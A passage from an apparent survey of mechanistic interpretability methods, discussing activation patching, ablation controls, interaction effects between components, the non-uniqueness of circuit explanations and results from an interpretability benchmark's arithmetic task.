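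On the harder versions of the task, a probe's depth predictions correlated with the true depth at 0.67, but removing the directions it used did not change the model's accuracy. Blocking the second layer's attention from the closing position to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 0.014. Activation patching pointed to the same step. Copying an activation from the intact run before the second layer's attention restored nothing, while copying it afterwards restored the right answer every time.

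The task partly explains why the model could do without depth. Choosing between ")" and "]" depends on the type of the most recent bracket still open, which can't be determined from the number of open brackets. The directions for depth and distance may also matter more than the ablation suggests. Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys and found that these directions help determine where the second layer attends. The model could therefore use this information to find the right bracket, but still complete the task after the ablation removes it from the hidden state.

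As described earlier, in the vision transformer that Huang and Chang trained to count shapes, copying the state of an image patch in the middle layers could change the count even though probes read the count poorly there. The token used for the final answer showed the reverse. A probe could read the count from it with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying its state between images changed the answer only in the last layers. This is probably because attention was still adding information from the patches, which could overwrite the copied count.

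A test with more shapes used a four-shape image and a one-shape image that had one shape in common. Copying the state of that shape's patches from the first image into the second raised the answer from 1 to 2. Adding the state of a second shape raised it to 3 in two of the layers, but adding two further shapes never produced a 4. The middle-layer states push the answer towards a higher count, but they don't seem to contain the exact number.

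## What an intervention can and cannot prove

Suppose a researcher copies one head's output from "2+3=" into "6+8=" and the answer changes from 14 to 10. That is the predicted answer if the head carries the first operand to the end of the prompt. But the step from "changing this head changes the answer" to "this head carries the first operand" depends on four premises:

1. The effect is specific to the quantity. Source prompts with the same first operand leave the answer alone, whatever else differs.
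2. The inserted activation is one that the model could produce itself.
3. The effect stays the same when other parts of the model change.
4. No rival mechanism predicts the same results.

The second premise fails when a subspace substitution activates a dormant direction. Self-repair undermines the third premise. The fourth fails when a copied list item could carry either a count or a position.

Even if all four hold, the conclusion covers only the prompts tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that interventions support claims about how an edit changes a measure over a set of prompts. We still largely cannot verify what the model would have answered to a particular prompt under an intervention nobody ran.

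### Controls for a specific effect

The most common control repeats the intervention on random components. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows why this control is not enough. Qwen3-0.6B chose between two answers, such as Paris and Stockholm, to questions about capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons in the same layers did almost nothing. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on rephrased questions and on ten new ones.

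But replacing the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions barely changed the answer. The activations were nearly constant across questions, so zeroing them removed something the answer depends on but that has no detectable connection to Paris. The corresponding control for a sum would replace a neuron's activation with its value from a different sum instead of with zero.

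Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used a wider range of controls on a task with words. Each example had three words, and the third repeated either the first or the second, depending on the rule. Wessel ran Gemma 2 2B on prompts with ten examples and moved activations into prompts with none. For the rule "repeat the first word", the results were:

| Change to the prompt without examples | Accuracy |
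|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Copy 16 heads believed to carry out the rule | 56% |
| Copy random heads from outside this group | below 1% |
| Add a vector built from average head outputs | 86% |
| Add a random vector of the same length | 0.5% |

The same prompt produced the first word when the copied activations came from examples of one rule and the second word when they came from examples of the other. This is good evidence that the copied activations carry the rule. The added vector is weaker evidence despite its higher score, because Wessel multiplied it by 25. The comparison with a random vector shows that size alone doesn't explain the effect, but it doesn't show that the model works this way at normal strength.

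Another control used source prompts with the same rule but entirely different words. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the rule raised accuracy with one example from 60% to 83%, whether or not the two prompts shared words. Source prompts with different words produced 69% of the effect of matching ones in Gemma and 52% in Qwen3-4B, so the heads in those models probably also carry some information about the words. The same test would work for a constant inferred from number pairs. If a head carries "add 3", its output from "5→8" should work as well as its output from "20→23".

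New prompt formats test whether a mechanism generalises beyond the prompts used to find it. Mamidanna and colleagues' stripped-down network, for example, worked on "The sum of A and B is" but failed on short word problems. Methods that learn a subspace especially need testing on new examples. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) criticises an experiment that learned one direction from a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only make the model return the source prompt's answer, without showing how the model found that answer.

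### Necessity and sufficiency

An intervention that breaks a correct answer tests whether a component is necessary, and one that restores the answer tests whether the component is sufficient. Both properties depend on what the rest of the model is doing.

A hypothetical circuit for "6+8=" has three attention heads and an MLP that adds whatever operands arrive. Head A brings the 6 to the last position, and head B brings the 8. Head A′ is a backup that brings the 6 if A doesn't.

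| Head A | Backup A′ | Head B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | 14 |
| off | on | on | 14 |
| on | off | on | 14 |
| off | off | on | wrong |
| on | on | off | wrong |
| off | off | off | wrong |

Head A is not necessary, because the model still answers 14 without it. But if B is on and both A and A′ are off, switching A back on is sufficient to restore the 14. Head B is necessary, but not sufficient when the other two are off. Heimersheim and Nanda compare an arrangement where either component is enough to an OR gate, and one where both are needed to an AND gate. A researcher who switches off one head at a time would find B and miss the other two. Switching off A and A′ together would show that the model needs at least one of them.

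### Changing two parts together

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, November 2026) explains what researchers can miss when they patch one component at a time. Suppose component B receives the output of component A, and the numbers a and b describe their respective outputs. In the simplest case, the relationship is a straight line, b = ma + c. Let a0 be the value of a in the unpatched run.

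If we patch A, the model recomputes B, so b = ma + c still holds. If we patch B, A keeps its original value, so a = a0. Every single patch therefore satisfies one of these two equations, and the interaction

(a − a0)(b − ma − c)

is always zero. We can add any multiple of it to a theory of how the readout depends on a and b without changing what the theory predicts for single patches.

Suppose a0 = 1, m = 2 and c = 0, so b is normally 2. In the first theory, the readout is a + b. The second theory adds the interaction term (a − 1)(b − 2a).

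| Intervention | a | b | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Set A to 3, let B recompute | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Set B to 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Set A to 3, hold B at 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Set A to 3 and B to 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

The theories agree on every single patch and disagree as soon as the researcher controls both components.

The number of such undetectable differences grows with the number of components. A polynomial of degree 3 in two variables, one per component, has 10 coefficients. Single patches determine only 7 independent combinations of them, leaving 3 dimensions (30.0%) undetermined. With five components, there are 56 coefficients and single patches determine 16 independent combinations, leaving 71.4% of the dimensions undetermined.

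These percentages apply only to linear connections. If the connection is a softmax, no polynomial interaction is completely undetectable in the simplified case that Kadu and colleagues analysed. Real models are not exactly linear either, and in 185 runs with pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, single patches could in principle detect every interaction up to degree 3. But the evidence from single patches was usually weak. In 171 of the runs, the interaction above was more than ten times as visible (in mean square) when both layers changed together.

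Kadu and colleagues propose a direct test that compares B's effect before and after a change to A:

T = [Y(both changed) − Y(only A changed)] − [Y(only B changed) − Y(neither changed)]

Y is the readout, and "only A changed" means that the researcher holds B at its original output. Ordinary patching of A does not hold B fixed. In the example, T is (8 − 5) − (6 − 3) = 0 under the first theory and (6 + 3) − (6 − 3) = 6 under the second.

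They ran this test on the circuit GPT-2 small uses for sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, where the model has to supply the name that has appeared only once. Component A was a head that reduces attention to the repeated name, and B was a head that copies the other name to the output. Changing A altered B's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. This is reassuring for researchers who measure heads one at a time, although the largest change within a run was typically 17.4%. In a preregistered replication on 24 new prompts, the changes stayed below both preset limits for all eight sentence templates. A comparison with heads outside the circuit was inconclusive because most of their values were too close to numerical noise.

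The test also fixed B's output, so it didn't measure whether A changes what B writes. A cubic model fitted to the single patches could not have replaced the test, because its predictions of T on new data were off by 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero.

Interactions may well be larger in sums, which the circuit does not compute. Changing the first operand from 6 to 5 makes 14 wrong if the second operand is 8, but right if it is 9. The effect of the head carrying the first operand on the score of 14 should therefore depend strongly on the head carrying the second. Kadu and colleagues did not test such a pair of heads.

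### Interactions with the rest of the model

A patched component also interacts with everything the researcher leaves alone. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two directions of patching differ by exactly this interaction:

effect of breaking = effect of restoring + interaction

Breaking and restoring both measure a component's effect, but the rest of the model processes the original prompt during breaking and the contrasting prompt during restoring. In the imaginary circuit, breaking head B has an effect, but restoring it with the other heads off has none, so its whole effect comes from interaction with those heads. The interaction is zero if later layers respond linearly, and tends to be small if the two prompts produce similar activations.

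In the GPT-2 circuit for names, restoring one head that copies the right name had an effect of 2.575 logits, the largest of all 144 heads. Breaking the same head caused a loss of only 0.294 logits, the 12th largest, because its interaction was −2.281. Four backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th when restored, but between 15th and 128th when broken. Restoring has the opposite weakness. It showed little or no effect for heads that detect repeated names, because those heads matter only when other heads use their output.

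The same problem affects a numerical task. For the greater-than task, the correlation between ranking heads by breaking and ranking them by restoring was only 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. The correlation was 0.996 for a grammar task whose prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. Which heads rank as most important for comparing years therefore depends as much on the direction of patching as on the model.

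Adding up the effects of individual heads can also mispredict their effect as a group. Removing the 26 heads of the name circuit reduced the right name's lead by 4.75 logits, but removing all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raised the right name's lead while the circuit was intact but lowered it once the circuit was removed. Similarly, in Hu and colleagues' work on adding a constant, the heads with the largest individual effects worked poorly as a group.

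Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it. A negative value can indicate backup heads, and a positive value can indicate heads that depend on others. Ruling out every interaction would require testing all combinations of components, which is impractical in a large model.

### More than one explanation

The fourth premise may be impossible to satisfy completely. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a 2025 study in which researchers listed every valid explanation of small networks trained on logical functions. They found several error-free circuits in the same network, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network under intervention. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

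*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) extends the argument to language models and proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. The proof assumes that the contributions of individual connections roughly add up. For example, if producing an answer takes a total contribution of 5, two connections that contribute 3 and 2 are enough, and so are two others that contribute 4 and 1.

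Yavuz found something similar by experiment, in models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. When asked for the villain who opposes the main character of *The Lion King*, a model should answer "Scar", but copying in 12 neurons' activations from a question about the main character made it answer "Simba". For this and other two-step questions, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. For some questions where copying all 12 changed the model's preferred answer, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could also change it. This happened for 3 of 10 such questions in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. In these cases, copying all 12 shows that they are enough to change the answer, but not that all of them are needed.

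Some of this variety is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an explanation depends on the level of detail, so a model can have more than one correct explanation. "It adds the two numbers" and "it adds their angles on several circles" can both be true. Wu and colleagues give the example of a network that computes x − x + x. It copies its input, and we can attribute the copying to either the first x or the last.

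A more serious problem arises when researchers can use any map from hidden states to the quantities in their hypothesis. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), the claim that a network implements an algorithm is vacuous without limits on this map. A sufficiently complex map could do the calculation itself, much as a probe can subtract two numbers that a hidden state only stores.

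Defenders of such explanations reply that an explanation can be useful without being unique or exact. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues that an approximate match can reflect a network's causal structure faithfully enough for genuine explanation. According to Wu and colleagues, the higher the interchange intervention accuracy, the more confidently we can use a simple causal model in place of the network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* adds that circuits with different connections can be functionally interchangeable, in which case it matters little which one a search finds.

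This reply is convincing for predictions about the kinds of prompts and interventions that researchers have tested. If "answer = a + b" predicts the results of 95% of new substitutions, it is useful whether or not another description does equally well. But good predictions for one kind of intervention don't guarantee good predictions for another. In the example with components A and B, both theories correctly predict the result of every patch to one component, but at least one of them is wrong about what happens when both components change.

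### Arithmetic in a shared benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare methods on the same tasks, which helps when many explanations are possible. Its arithmetic task contains about 75,000 additions and subtractions of numbers with up to two digits, phrased in six ways, such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?". Every prompt comes with fixed contrasting prompts, so all methods are tested on the same inputs.

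The first part of the benchmark tests how well a method finds circuits. The method ranks the model's connections, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on up to all of them. At each size, it compares the circuit's logit difference with the full model's. The final score is the average gap, so 0 means a perfect match at every size. Mueller and colleagues ran the arithmetic task only on Llama 3.1 8B, because their other capable models split numbers into digits.

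| How the method ranks connections | Gap on arithmetic |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 |
| By the estimated effect of whole components | 0.28 |
| By similarity of activations, with no intervention | 0.22 |
| Edge attribution patching, with average activations | 0.07 |
| Edge attribution patching, with contrasting prompts | 0.01 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over several steps | 0.00 |

Gradient methods thus find small sets of connections that reproduce Llama's preference between two answers almost perfectly. This doesn't reveal what those connections compute.

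The second part asks where a model stores a particular quantity, which for arithmetic is the carry. In "17+25=", the units add up to 12, so a 1 carries over to the tens. In "30+47=", nothing carries over. If a researcher copies only the carry from the second prompt into the first, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The table shows how often the model gave the predicted answer in the best layer:

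| What the researchers replaced | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The whole hidden state | 35% | 45% |
| Selected entries of the hidden state | 43% | 58% |
| A subspace learned by distributed alignment search | 35% | 65% |

Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as no better than chance and the Llama results as showing only faint signs of success. Several of the same methods scored 99% or 100% when used to locate the chosen answer in multiple-choice questions, so the methods were not generally at fault.

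The models may have no separate carry. That would fit Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1 8B adds with periodic codes, because a model that adds angles could add 17 and 25 to get 42 without representing the carry separately. Mueller and colleagues also suggest that the carry may exist in a form that no direction in the hidden state captures.

Researchers have since tried more flexible methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition based on the benchmark, says that combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects worked well for finding circuits, and that non-linear maps were substantially better at locating quantities. But a non-linear map is also better able than a linear one to compute a carry from the operands' digits itself. Training the same map on a model with random weights would show how much of the score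 comes from the map.
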